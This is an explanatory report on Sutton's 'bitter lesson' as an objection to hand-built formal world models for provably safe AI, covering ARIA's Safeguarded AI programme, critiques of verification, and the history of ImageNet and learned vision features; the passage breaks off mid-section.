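# The bitter lesson objection to hand-engineered formal world models

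## The objection and what it is aimed at

Some researchers want to make advanced AI safe by mathematical proof. Before such a system acts, a computer would check that nothing it can do leads outside limits that people have set. This check requires a formal world model, which is a description of the system's surroundings in a mathematical or programming language, precise enough to prove what would happen if the system took a given action. The bitter lesson objection is that people cannot write such descriptions well enough by hand, and that models learned from data will overtake hand-written ones, as learned methods did in computer vision and games.

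The objection takes its name from Richard Sutton's two-page essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. The essay doesn't mention safety or proof, so people who raise the objection need premises that Sutton didn't supply.

### What Sutton argued

Sutton's explanation is that the cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, a generalised form of Moore's law, but a typical research project ends before the fall makes much difference. Computation therefore looks fixed during the project, and the obvious way to improve a program is to add human knowledge, such as which chess positions are strong or how the vocal tract produces speech. A little later, far more computation becomes available. Methods that can use it improve with little extra work, while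 those built on human knowledge mostly cannot use it.

Sutton drew four observations from the history. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term and pleases the researcher. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, scaling up computation through search and learning. Search means trying many possible courses of action and comparing where they lead, as a chess program does when it looks ahead. Learning means adjusting a program's parameters to fit data or the results of its own play. Sutton thought both methods could make use of unlimited computation.

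His evidence came from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In speech recognition, he cited a competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA in the 1970s. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unobserved states and estimate the probabilities statistically, and which needed much more computation. The statistical methods won, and over the following decades statistics and computation came to dominate all of natural language processing. Deep learning then went further in the same direction, with less built-in knowledge and far more data.

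Sutton wrote that human knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", but he thought that in practice they tend to. He argued that time spent on one is not spent on the other, that people become attached to the approach they have invested in, and that hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it less able to take advantage of more computation.

The passage most relevant to formal world models comes near the end. Sutton wrote that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". He argued that these belong to the outside world, whose complexity is endless, and that designers should build in only the methods by which a system can find and capture that complexity. A hand-engineered world model of a factory or a road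 consists almost entirely of what Sutton wanted left out. It has coordinates for space, an inventory of objects, and rules for how other agents may behave, and it uses symmetries (the same physics holds at both ends of the room) to keep the description short. Anyone who accepts the passage as written has to conclude that building such a model is a mistake from the start.

Sutton does not follow the passage quite strictly. Earlier in the essay he describes modern vision networks, with approval, as using only convolution and certain kinds of invariance. Convolution is a built-in symmetry, since the network treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the image.

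The essay also covers less than its reputation suggests. Its examples all concern task performance, such as how well a system wins games, recognises words or interprets images. Sutton made no claim about assurance artefacts, which include models that engineers write to prove something about a system. These exist to justify confidence in the system and need not do its job.

### What a safety proof consists of

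*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the family of proposals that the objection targets. These proposals require a world model, a safety specification that states precisely which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves or bounds how far the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model.

Suppose a robot arm moves parts in a workshop where a person stands in a marked zone. The specification is that no part of the arm ever enters the zone. Dalrymple and colleagues count staying inside a safe region among the specifications that control engineers already write routinely. The world model describes how the arm moves under each motor command, including how it brakes. If the arm approaches the zone at speed *v* and brakes with deceleration *b*, it travels a further *v*²/(2*b*) before stopping, ignoring reaction time. If braking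 varies with the load, the engineers may know only that *b* is between 4 and 6 metres per second squared. At one metre per second, the arm then needs between 8.3 and 12.5 centimetres to stop. The verifier therefore has to show that at this speed the arm's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, always starts braking at least 12.5 centimetres from the zone.

This model is nondeterministic. It allows any braking value within a range and assigns no probabilities, so the proof must cover every value in the range. The model is sound if it allows everything the real arm can do. Let *R*(*x*, *u*) be the set of states the real arm can reach from state *x* under command *u*, and *M*(*x*, *u*) the set that the model allows. Soundness requires *R*(*x*, *u*) ⊆ *M*(*x*, *u*) for every state and command. A model that meets this condition is a sound over-approximation. It may also allow behaviour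 that the real arm cannot produce, but whatever the verifier proves safe in it is safe in reality. If the brakes wear down to 3 metres per second squared, the model is unsound because its range excludes that value. The arm then needs 16.7 centimetres to stop and ends up about 4 centimetres inside the zone, although every line of the proof is correct.

The engineers could protect themselves by assuming almost nothing about the brakes, say any deceleration above 0.1. The arm would then have to start braking five metres from the zone, and an arm with a reach of two metres could never work at that speed. Here the guarantee has become vacuous: the model is so cautious that it forbids nearly all useful actions. (A guarantee is equally vacuous if it promises nothing anyone cares about.)

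The arm's policy may be a large neural network that nobody understands. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how developers produce the AI system, as long as the verifier can establish that its behaviour meets the specification. To that extent the proposals are consistent with Sutton's view of agents, and the dispute is over the world model used to check them.

### The objection in numbered form

With these terms the objection comes out as follows.

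1. In any domain of real complexity, hand-engineered world models will be less accurate than models learned from data, and cheaper computation will widen the gap.
2. A safety proof is worth having only if the world model behind it is accurate.
3. If the builders make up for inaccuracy by leaving more possibilities open, the guarantee becomes vacuous, or so restrictive that systems without guarantees win the market.
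4. So safety proofs from hand-engineered world models will be useless or uncompetitive.

Only premise 1 draws on Sutton, and it extends his claim from agents to models of their surroundings. People who think built-in knowledge keeps its value in some domains deny this premise. Their disagreement is the oldest part of the debate, and the report covers it more fully below.

Those who deny premise 2 hold that it confuses accuracy with soundness. The workshop engineers' model predicts stopping distances only to within about four centimetres, but the proof holds as long as the brakes stay above the assumed minimum. A network trained on the arm's records might predict an ordinary stop to the millimetre and still provide no bound on the worst one. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a world model need not be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system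 works. This reply gets weaker as specifications get broader. Whether a chatbot's advice will harm somebody can depend on many different facts about the world, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that formalising such a requirement would take a very detailed model.

One can accept that hand-built models are inaccurate, and that this matters, but still deny premise 3. Caution reduces the robot arm's working space by only a few centimetres, too little to matter in a factory. Nobody can predict people's behaviour in detail, so Dalrymple and colleagues again suggest nondeterminism, where the model specifies a set of possible behaviours for each person and the proof has to cover them all. The amount of useful action this leaves must vary a great deal. A car still has plenty of room to move if the model allows a pedestrian to step in any direction at walking pace, but a trading system can do nothing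 useful if the model allows any price to move in any way.

Another reply accepts all three premises but denies that the conclusion applies to formal models in general, since they need not be hand-engineered. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people can write adequate models by hand for systems that deal with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. For those cases they propose learning the model from data or having language models write it as a program. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for agents that refine a predictive model as they act and build alongside it a symbolic abstraction to use for verification. The paper presents this as a vision, though it cites some early results, including world models learned with a measurable abstraction error. This approach replaces the problem of accuracy with the problem of making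 a learned model checkable.

### Disputes over the lesson itself

Much of the debate about Sutton's essay concerns premise 1. Michael Nielsen, who described himself as a non-expert outsider writing rough notes, agreed with a good deal of the essay but found its history too neat. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined roughly 200 million positions a second at its peak, which fits Sutton's account. But it also evaluated positions using about 8,000 features, many of which came from deep knowledge of chess and expert analysis of games its predecessors had lost. Nielsen guessed, admitting he had no evidence, that the approach of AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program that learned chess by playing itself, would have lost heavily to Deep Blue if someone had tried it in 1997. He objected to Sutton's word "ultimately" because it might mean five years or a hundred. The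 timescale matters for safety because someone who has to approve a system next year needs a method that works by then.

Nielsen also thought Sutton's examples were one-sided. Nobody uses deep learning to build an operating system or a pocket calculator, and human insight has contributed far more than Moore's law to factoring large integers. He argued that replying that these are not AI problems only avoids the difficulty by definition. He quoted the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who said that some problems, such as lattice field theory, are nearly hopeless for traditional deep learning until one enforces the symmetries of the physics. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that the lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. If Rezende is right, premise 1 is much more likely to hold for a model of shoppers than for a model of a robot arm.

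Sutton's defenders could answer that symmetries help only until there is enough computation to do without them. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) summarises work by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, who fitted scaling laws to neural force fields, which are networks that predict the forces between atoms. Networks with the physical symmetries built in kept their advantage as scale grew, and the exponent of the scaling law depended on the architecture. This result counts against one of the four items on Sutton's list, at least where the relevant symmetry is unambiguous. It gives less support to hand-engineered models in general, because these networks still learn the forces from data. *The Illusion of Replacement* also remarks that most of the wider debate has relied on assertion and isolated demonstrations, which is true of both sides.

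*Epistemic Compression* (2026) argues that Sutton is right when data is plentiful and the setting is stable. When conditions shift, it argues, simple methods that encode domain knowledge do better, because experts discard spurious correlations before a model can absorb them. This exception would matter for safety guarantees, which have to cover conditions absent from the training data. But the claim is as sweeping as Sutton's, and experts also build in assumptions that turn out to be false. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes a more modest distinction, accepting the lesson but separating domain knowledge from specialisation. It argues that builders of protein-folding systems will need to know less and less about proteins, but that a system that handles only proteins will keep an edge. A world model for one workshop could likewise be narrow without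 being hand-written.

Sutton disagrees with the many people who regard language models, the systems behind chatbots, as the lesson's greatest vindication. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he told Dwarkesh Patel that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to supersede them. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called them both a positive and a negative example. In ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Anna Rogers argued that scaling has increased the dependence on handmade material, because somebody has to write every good text, whereas a program can generate unlimited games of Go by playing against itself. If a model with fitted weights can depend as much on human knowledge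 as one that people wrote out in equations, the line between learned and hand-engineered is blurrier than premise 1 suggests.

Sutton told Patel that an agent needs a world model, but he wants the agent to learn it. He calls it a "transition model", which predicts what will follow from the agent's actions, and lists it alongside a policy, perception and a value function that predicts long-term success. In the Sequoia Capital interview he called any simulation of the world "microscopic" and said that no such program will contain the friction and wear in a robot's motors or the thoughts of other people. Khurram Javed, his co-founder at the company Oak Lab, argued that a simulator built by people improves only when people notice that something is wrong, while an agent could keep correcting a model of its own.

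This is the best case for premise 1 that either of them has made, but it also raises problems for learned models. If the world is so much bigger than any mind, a learned model is a severe approximation too, as Sutton accepts, and it is hard to prove anything about a model that never stops changing. He exempted games and mathematics, where people already know the model because they know the rules. He told Patel that the bitter lesson was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history", seventy years long, and that it need not hold for the next seventy.

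## The Safeguarded AI programme: a plan to build formal models of the world

The proposal that draws the objection most directly comes from David Dalrymple, a software engineer known online as davidad and the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Dalrymple wanted a formal model of nearly everything a powerful AI system could affect. The system would act only on plans that a computer had proved safe in that model. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government, hired Dalrymple as a programme director. Since mid-2024 it has run Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop the idea.

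### Dalrymple's original plan

Kolly and Segerie describe the plan in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), written after discussions with Dalrymple, who proofread it. Language models with close to human-level general ability read the scientific literature, about two million papers, and use it to write a formal model of the world. People direct the work and check the model line by line. Other language models help the people affected to state, in the model's terms, which outcomes they want to rule out. An AI agent then learns by trial and error inside the model, much as a chess program learns on a simulated board, until it finds a policy that does well in the model.

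Before anyone uses the policy, a verifier tries to prove that it stays within the stated limits. Only a policy with such a proof goes through further tests and then acts in the real world for a limited period, perhaps a week, after which its operators can withdraw it and start again. ARIA later called this kind of arrangement a gatekeeper, because the AI may propose anything but only what passes the check can be used.

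So even in 2023, the plan was for machines to write most of the model. It is still a natural target for the bitter lesson objection, because people design the language the model is written in and must be able to read the result. Kolly and Segerie pictured a cross between Google Earth and two video games, one set in a city and one about space flight. The model would describe the world at several scales and use the finer ones only where necessary. If a robot works in a room with a chemistry experiment under way, the model needs enough chemistry to rule out an explosion. Without the experiment, it can generally ignore the microscopic scale.

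Where scientists disagree, the model would hold several theories at once. Dalrymple wanted to handle this with infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decisions under uncertainty that does not demand a probability for everything. Roughly, if *M* is the set of candidate models, a policy π is worth only what it achieves in the least favourable one:

value(π) = min over *m* in *M* of E*ₘ*[value of π]

A standard pricing model may describe a share well on most days, but nobody can say how probable an unprecedented crash is. The set can include a model with the crash in it, and the policy then has to perform acceptably in that model too. Kolly and Segerie acknowledged that this gives no protection against possibilities that nobody thought to include.

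The plan rests on several hypotheses. *Scientific sufficiency* is the hypothesis that a model can be precise enough for behaviour verified in it to carry over to reality, yet require little enough computation for an agent to train in it. *Model-checking feasibility* is the hypothesis that a verifier can prove useful bounds on what the agent will do in a model of that size. Kolly and Segerie reported that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and about a million in 2022, but that checks on agents trained by reinforcement learning still worked only in simple environments. A further hypothesis is that the specification needs only fairly crude limits to prevent disaster. For example, Dalrymple noted that keeping sound below 80 decibels protects people's hearing without requiring any understanding of music.

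The bitter lesson objection mainly challenges scientific sufficiency. Dalrymple agreed that the model would be one of humanity's most significant scientific projects, but believed it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. As encouragement, Kolly and Segerie pointed out that people have already made *Microsoft Flight Simulator*. This is weak support, because an error too small for any player to notice could still invalidate a proof.

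### Six levels of world model

In their 2024 paper, Dalrymple and colleagues were more cautious about what kind of model is possible. They graded world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The right-hand column below applies these levels to the workshop robot arm.

| Level | World model | For the robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data | Engineers train the policy on past runs and write nothing down about braking |
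| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network predicts where the arm will stop |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models made by humans | The generator proposes several accounts of braking, and engineers check that it takes their own seriously |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-generated, that human experts have audited in full | Engineers read and approve every equation |
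| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | The braking range follows by proof from the physics of the brake |
| 5 | None. The specification holds in every possible world | The controller never sends more than a set voltage, whatever happens around it |

The scale measures assurance, and a model at a higher level is not necessarily more accurate. A network at level 1 might predict the arm's movements better than any model at level 3. Someone who follows Sutton would expect this, and would expect the difference to grow. The scale also does not separate hand-written models from learned ones. Dalrymple and colleagues thought that a model learned from data could reach level 2, or level 4 if it passed extra checks. They thought that programs written by language models could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audited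 them.

They recommended writing models by hand only where engineers know or control the surroundings, as with aircraft controllers. They argued that writing the model by hand in these cases gives the best understanding of what it assumes and where it stops applying. For people, economies and ecosystems, they preferred machine-written or learned models, which concedes much of premise 1 in the domains where the objection is most persuasive.

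Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledged problems with the alternatives. The main difficulty with machine-written programs would be predictive accuracy, and learned models are often confidently wrong in new situations. The researchers doubted that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would amount to a general artificial intelligence. They suggested that one system could use strict models for sensors and machinery and looser ones for people.

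Their first answer to the objection that the world is too complex for any adequate model was that the guarantee can account for the model's unreliability. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof over *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)*ⁿ*. This bound is weak for long tasks unless ε is very small. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability after a thousand steps is only 37%, and raising it to 99% requires an error rate of about one in a hundred thousand.

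They also argued that an AI could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans only in a world predictable enough to model. But a dangerous system only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, while a verifier has to bound the results of everything the system might do. The system's knowledge may also be in a form nobody can read. Finally, they answered that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true and is a reason to write assumptions down, but it doesn't show that a proof from them will be strong enough to be useful.

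### Objections to feasibility

Kolly and Segerie wrote that the model could leave out advanced physics and start from quantum chemistry, because a policy that passed the check would be cautious enough to avoid risky physics experiments. A reader who had spent years simulating quantum chemistry objected to their use of the word "only". The reader said that simulations could not reliably predict whether a material would be a superconductor, and that simulating quantum effects on the motion of atomic nuclei in a one-nanometre cube took days on hundreds of processor cores. Yet people want advanced AI partly because it might find materials and mechanisms that current approximations miss.

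Another reader answered that Dalrymple's world model is a very coarse projection of the world and is not meant as a simulation. Such a model does not need to compute every atom, but where it is too coarse to rule out a harmful reaction, the verifier has to reject any plan that might cause one. Those plans may include many of the discoveries people hope for. The chemist did not think this problem made the whole scheme unworkable, and suggested that the AI supply recipes for people to try under tight security.

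Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argued more broadly that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has the symbols for the parts of the world that matter. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used a formal tool to show that the onboard software would not fail through its own bugs, but this established nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cited attributed roughly a fifth of the total risk to programming faults.

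Dickson then considered what it would take to prove that a DNA sequence is harmless to people. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. The starting data would also be missing. Google researchers had spent years mapping about a millionth of one human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

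A critic replied that Dickson was attacking a straw man, because nobody had proposed simulating bodies. Dalrymple and colleagues do mention a much narrower requirement, DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. But in the same paper they also describe a system that uses a model of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify that the risk from any given sequence stays below a set bound. Dickson's argument is strong against this second example but weak against the first.

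Dickson also expected that advances in AI would not help formal verification much until it was too late. For software proofs, at least, this was too pessimistic. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) describes how a team used general-purpose AI, with no special training in theorem proving, to translate the widely used compression library zlib into the proof language Lean. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

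Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software testing tool and turned down an offer to co-author the 2024 paper, supports verification as one method among several. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argued that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality, and that the time would be better spent asking directly what could go wrong. Hatfield-Dodds also doubted that explicit software would outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. This is close to Sutton's claim, but it concerns the system that does the job rather than the world model. Dalrymple's plan allows that system to be a neural network, so the objection applies mainly to proposals to replace networks with verified programs.

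Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 paper, made one such proposal. He suggested that an AI working in a dangerous setting should have to hand over a program or a simple controller, with a proof that it is safe. One critic thought this would almost certainly be cripplingly uncompetitive, which is a commercial version of premise 3 of the objection.

One of these disagreements led to a bet. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) discussed projects that could test the approach, including a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against Ben Goldhaber's $1,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins if no such lock has been designed, with at least three working copies, by the end of 2026, or if somebody later picks it. Goldhaber wins if credible experts have tried and failed to pick it by the end of 2027. A lock is a good test of whether engineers can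 model a physical object well enough to defeat an intelligent opponent. But it is much smaller and easier to control than a city or an economy, so success would be little evidence that engineers could model those.

The hardest complaint to answer is about missing prototypes. The 2023 roadmap called for a toy version of the method in the video game *Super Mario* by the end of that year. One of the two people who wrote it later reviewed progress and found that, after almost two years, nobody had published one. The complaint is that an easy demonstration should have existed by then, and that people needed to know if it was hard. A reader who had studied infra-Bayesianism for half a year could not work out what the *Super Mario* version was supposed to be. ARIA eventually invited proposals for small working versions in video games. Another reviewer found the cost comparison with the Large Hadron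 Collider very implausible, and proposed a provably safe robot factory as the minimum the approach must achieve to be useful.

### The change of course at ARIA

ARIA originally divided the programme into three parts. Mathematicians would design languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Machine-learning researchers would develop AI systems able to use these languages. Other teams would apply the results to physical systems such as power grids and supply chains. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the mathematical work aims to model a wide range of domains by sound over-approximation. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams would work on the applications. One team in the programme interviewed more than 80 people in the biopharmaceutical supply chain and built a library of mathematical models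 of its processes.

ARIA later dropped the machine-learning part of the programme. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than expected. As the deadline for teams to apply to do the specialised research approached, Dalrymple had come to think it more likely than not that no applicant would be worth funding, because general models would soon acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they could simply stop this part of the work.

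The agency later cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications too, though it let existing projects finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, says these projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to powerful AI than an open chat service. That plan assumed that developers might hold back high-risk systems, and ARIA considered the assumption disproved. Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, became director.

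Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, moved the £18 million once intended for machine learning into tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check formal models, specifications and proofs. The change was also political, because international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely in the near future. The first target is cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals from the same month, argues that an attack made only by sending data to a machine works by making code behave in ways its designers did not intend. If a proof confines the code to its specified behaviour, the attacker has no unintended behaviour to exploit. Teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one for an independent team to attack it, and one to review the results and choose the next target.

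ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It still accepts proposals and reviews them every quarter.

### Conceding the lesson or using it

ARIA's decision of November 2025 fits Sutton's pattern well. The agency had planned to fund specialised machine learning for producing formal models and proofs, but general AI models made that work unnecessary before it began. ARIA still wants the formal models and proofs, and now expects to get them more cheaply as AI improves. Sutton objected to built-in knowledge because it gains little from additional computation. That objection is much weaker if machines write the formal models, and finding proofs is a form of search, one of the two general methods Sutton recommended.

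However, this works better for proofs than for models. The cybersecurity call says that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because a small program can check a proof no matter how an AI found it. No such program can check that a model of a pump or a hospital allows everything the real one might do, so people have to establish that by measurement and judgement. Ammann's thesis accepts that as proofs become more common, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and it includes funding for work on helping people review these. Premise 1 is about the quality of the world model, so making proofs easier to produce barely affects it.

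The difficulty is smaller in cybersecurity because software is already a formal object. Sutton exempted games and mathematics from the need to learn a model because people know the rules, and this is nearly true of software too. But according to the call, the behaviour of processors is usually described only in prose manuals hundreds of pages long, with ambiguities that come to light when two implementations behave differently. The call also excludes phishing, misconfigured systems and physical leaks of information. It cites an estimate that purely digital attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

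ARIA cited urgency and the faster feedback available in software as its reasons for the change. It cancelled the second round of physical projects without claiming that the models in the first had been inadequate. The change is therefore poor evidence that formal models of physical systems fail, although a sceptic could call it a retreat from the physical world. Success with firewalls and operating systems would not show that such models work, either.

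The mathematical part of the programme is more exposed to Sutton's criticism. Ammann wants one common language that can express differential equations, random processes, circuits and neural networks, and compares it to the relational model of 1970, the basis for the database language SQL. People would design the language, and AI agents would do most of the writing in it. Sutton allowed designers to build in methods for finding and capturing complexity, and a sufficiently general language might count as one. But it might instead be a human way of organising the world that capable AI systems would do better without. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same modelling task with and without the language.

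Ammann's thesis leaves models of climate, epidemics and the economy for a later stage, and suggests that verification in these domains may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model can still be wrong about the world, so a policy that is safe in the model may cause harm in the real world.

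## Computer vision: from designed features to learned ones

Computer vision is probably the clearest example of the pattern Sutton described, though he gave it only a few lines. He wrote that early researchers thought of vision as a search for edges, for generalised cylinders (tube-like shapes from which a program could assemble a body or a chair) or for SIFT features, and that the field has since discarded all of this. A feature here is a list of numbers that summarises part of an image and helps a program recognise what the image contains. For decades people designed features by hand, but neural networks now learn them from data and recognise objects far better.

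### How a designed feature works

*Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004) describes SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, a method for finding the same object in different photographs. SIFT blurs a photograph by increasing amounts and subtracts each version from the next, which makes spots and corners stand out. It keeps a point if its value is either higher than those of all 26 neighbours in position and scale or lower than all of them. It then finds the direction in which brightness changes most strongly around the point and measures everything relative to that direction, so that turning the photograph makes little difference. Finally, it divides the surrounding patch into a 4×4 grid and adds up the brightness changes in each square along eight directions, which gives a descriptor of 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. A photograph of 500×500 pixels yields about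 2,000 descriptors.

To recognise an object, the program looks up each descriptor in a database made from pictures of known objects. It accepts a match only if the nearest entry is clearly closer than the second nearest, a rule that removed 90% of the false matches and less than 5% of the correct ones. At least three matches must then agree on where the object is and how it is turned. Lowe took the idea of the grid from a model of neurons in the visual cortex and set many of the constants by experiment. Sutton objected to this kind of work, in which researchers build their ideas of how people think into the program.

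HOG, short for histograms of oriented gradients, applies similar measurements to a whole window of the image. Dalal and Triggs (2005), in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*, used a window of 64×128 pixels, about the shape of a standing person. They divided it into cells of 8×8 pixels and recorded the strength of the brightness changes in each cell along nine directions. They then grouped the cells into 105 overlapping blocks of four and evened out the contrast within each block. This gives 105 × 4 × 9 = 3,780 numbers, which form a vector *x*. A linear classifier computes

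score(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b*

and reports a person if the score is above zero. Training on labelled pictures sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, so an edge where a shoulder usually appears might come to count in favour of a person. People designed everything in *x*. The method separated people from background almost perfectly on the existing test set, so Dalal and Triggs had to assemble a harder one, with more than 1,800 annotated images of people.

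### The ImageNet result of 2012

From 2010, an annual competition compared such systems on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by hand. Entrants trained their systems on about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. The main measure was top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among a system's five guesses.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' report, calls 2012 a turning point. A University of Toronto team entered a convolutional network that learned its features from pixel colours and had an error of 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training data. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, combined statistical summaries of designed features with linear classifiers and had an error of 26.2%. An Oxford entry that used SIFT in a similar way had an error of 27.0%. The 2011 winner, also built on designed features,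 had an error of 25.8%, so the older approach had stopped improving on this test, as Sutton's account would predict.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the winning network, which had 60 million parameters and five convolutional layers. By 2014 almost every team used convolutional networks. The later figures below come from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained person's error at about 5%.

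| Year | Winner | Features | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | designed | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | designed | 25.8% |
| 2012 | Toronto (AlexNet) | learned | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | learned | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | learned | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | learned | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | learned | 2.25% |

After 2017 the organisers retired the classification contest because there was little left to measure.

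### Doing without convolution

These networks still had some knowledge of images built in. Besides its symmetry, convolution makes a network combine nearby pixels before distant ones. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) removed most of this built-in knowledge in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. They cut each image into square patches and fed them to a transformer, the type of network behind language models, as if they were words in a sentence. A 224×224-pixel image becomes 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. Any patch can influence any other from the first layer, and the network has to learn from data which patches are neighbours.

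With only ImageNet's 1.3 million images to train on, this Vision Transformer did a few percentage points worse than convolutional networks of similar size, and its larger version did worse than its smaller one. With 14 million to 300 million images it drew level or moved ahead. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", where inductive bias means the assumptions built into a network before it sees any data. Their best model labelled 88.55% of ImageNet's test images correctly with its first guess. The best convolutional network scored 88.5%, so the difference in accuracy was tiny, but that network had taken about five times as much computation to train. (The researchers cautioned that training schedules and other choices also affect this cost.)

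This is stronger evidence for Sutton's argument than the 2012 result. He had written that modern networks had only convolution and certain kinds of invariance built in, and researchers later found that convolution helped mainly when data was scarce.

Since then, researchers have also reduced their dependence on human labels. DINOv3, which Meta released in 2025, learns from unlabelled images. *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026) compares networks that label every pixel of an outdoor scene. On images of 768×768 pixels, a DINOv3 transformer with 840 million parameters scored 74.68%, while a supervised model with 3 billion parameters and a more specialised architecture scored 66.05%. The report found that the way a network was pretrained mattered more than its size.

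Convolution is still in use. According to *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026), DINOv3 also comes in convolutional versions, which were trained to imitate a much larger model. *MAPS* (2026) lists the 2012 design, with 61 million parameters and 56.5% accuracy on the first guess, and ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network with 89 million parameters and 84.1% accuracy. Both learned from the same ImageNet data. The newer network does far more arithmetic per image, but people's improvements to architecture and training must account for part of the gain. Those improvements reflect knowledge about how to build networks, which Sutton did not object to.

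By 2026 general-purpose AI models had begun to overtake specialised vision networks. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) tested six general-purpose models on 55 benchmarks in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat the specialist systems at detecting objects (89.1 against 78.4) and at outlining them (81.3 against 77.0). It did worse than the specialists at estimating depth, and its error in reconstructing three-dimensional scenes was 2.3 times the specialist's. These weaknesses matter for safety proofs, which often depend on distances. They don't justify a return to designed features, because the specialist systems that beat it also learn from data.

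### What the competition measured

All these figures measure task performance. SIFT and HOG were parts of recognition systems, and researchers dropped them when other methods made fewer errors. Nobody had used them to prove that a system would detect every pedestrian. The ImageNet result therefore can't show that formal world models are bad at supporting proofs, because none of the methods it compared were built for that purpose.

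Designed features made a few things provable. Suppose a change of lighting turns every brightness value *I* into *aI* + *c*, with *a* positive. The constant *c* disappears when Lowe's program subtracts one pixel from another, and the factor *a* disappears when it scales the 128 numbers to a fixed overall length. The descriptor stays exactly the same, provided the camera doesn't saturate. A linear score over 3,780 numbers is also much easier to analyse than a network with 60 million parameters, so the change to learned features had drawbacks. But no theorem connected the 128 numbers with the presence of any particular object, so Lowe could only measure how well the descriptors worked for recognition. When a flat surface turned away from the camera, for example, more than half of the matches remained correct up to about 50 degrees.

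It is hard to see how there could have been one. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) tries to define a pedestrian in logic, as an object with the right parts:

Leg(*l*) ∧ Leg(*l′*) ∧ Torso(*t*) ∧ Arm(*a*) ∧ Arm(*a′*) ∧ Head(*h*)

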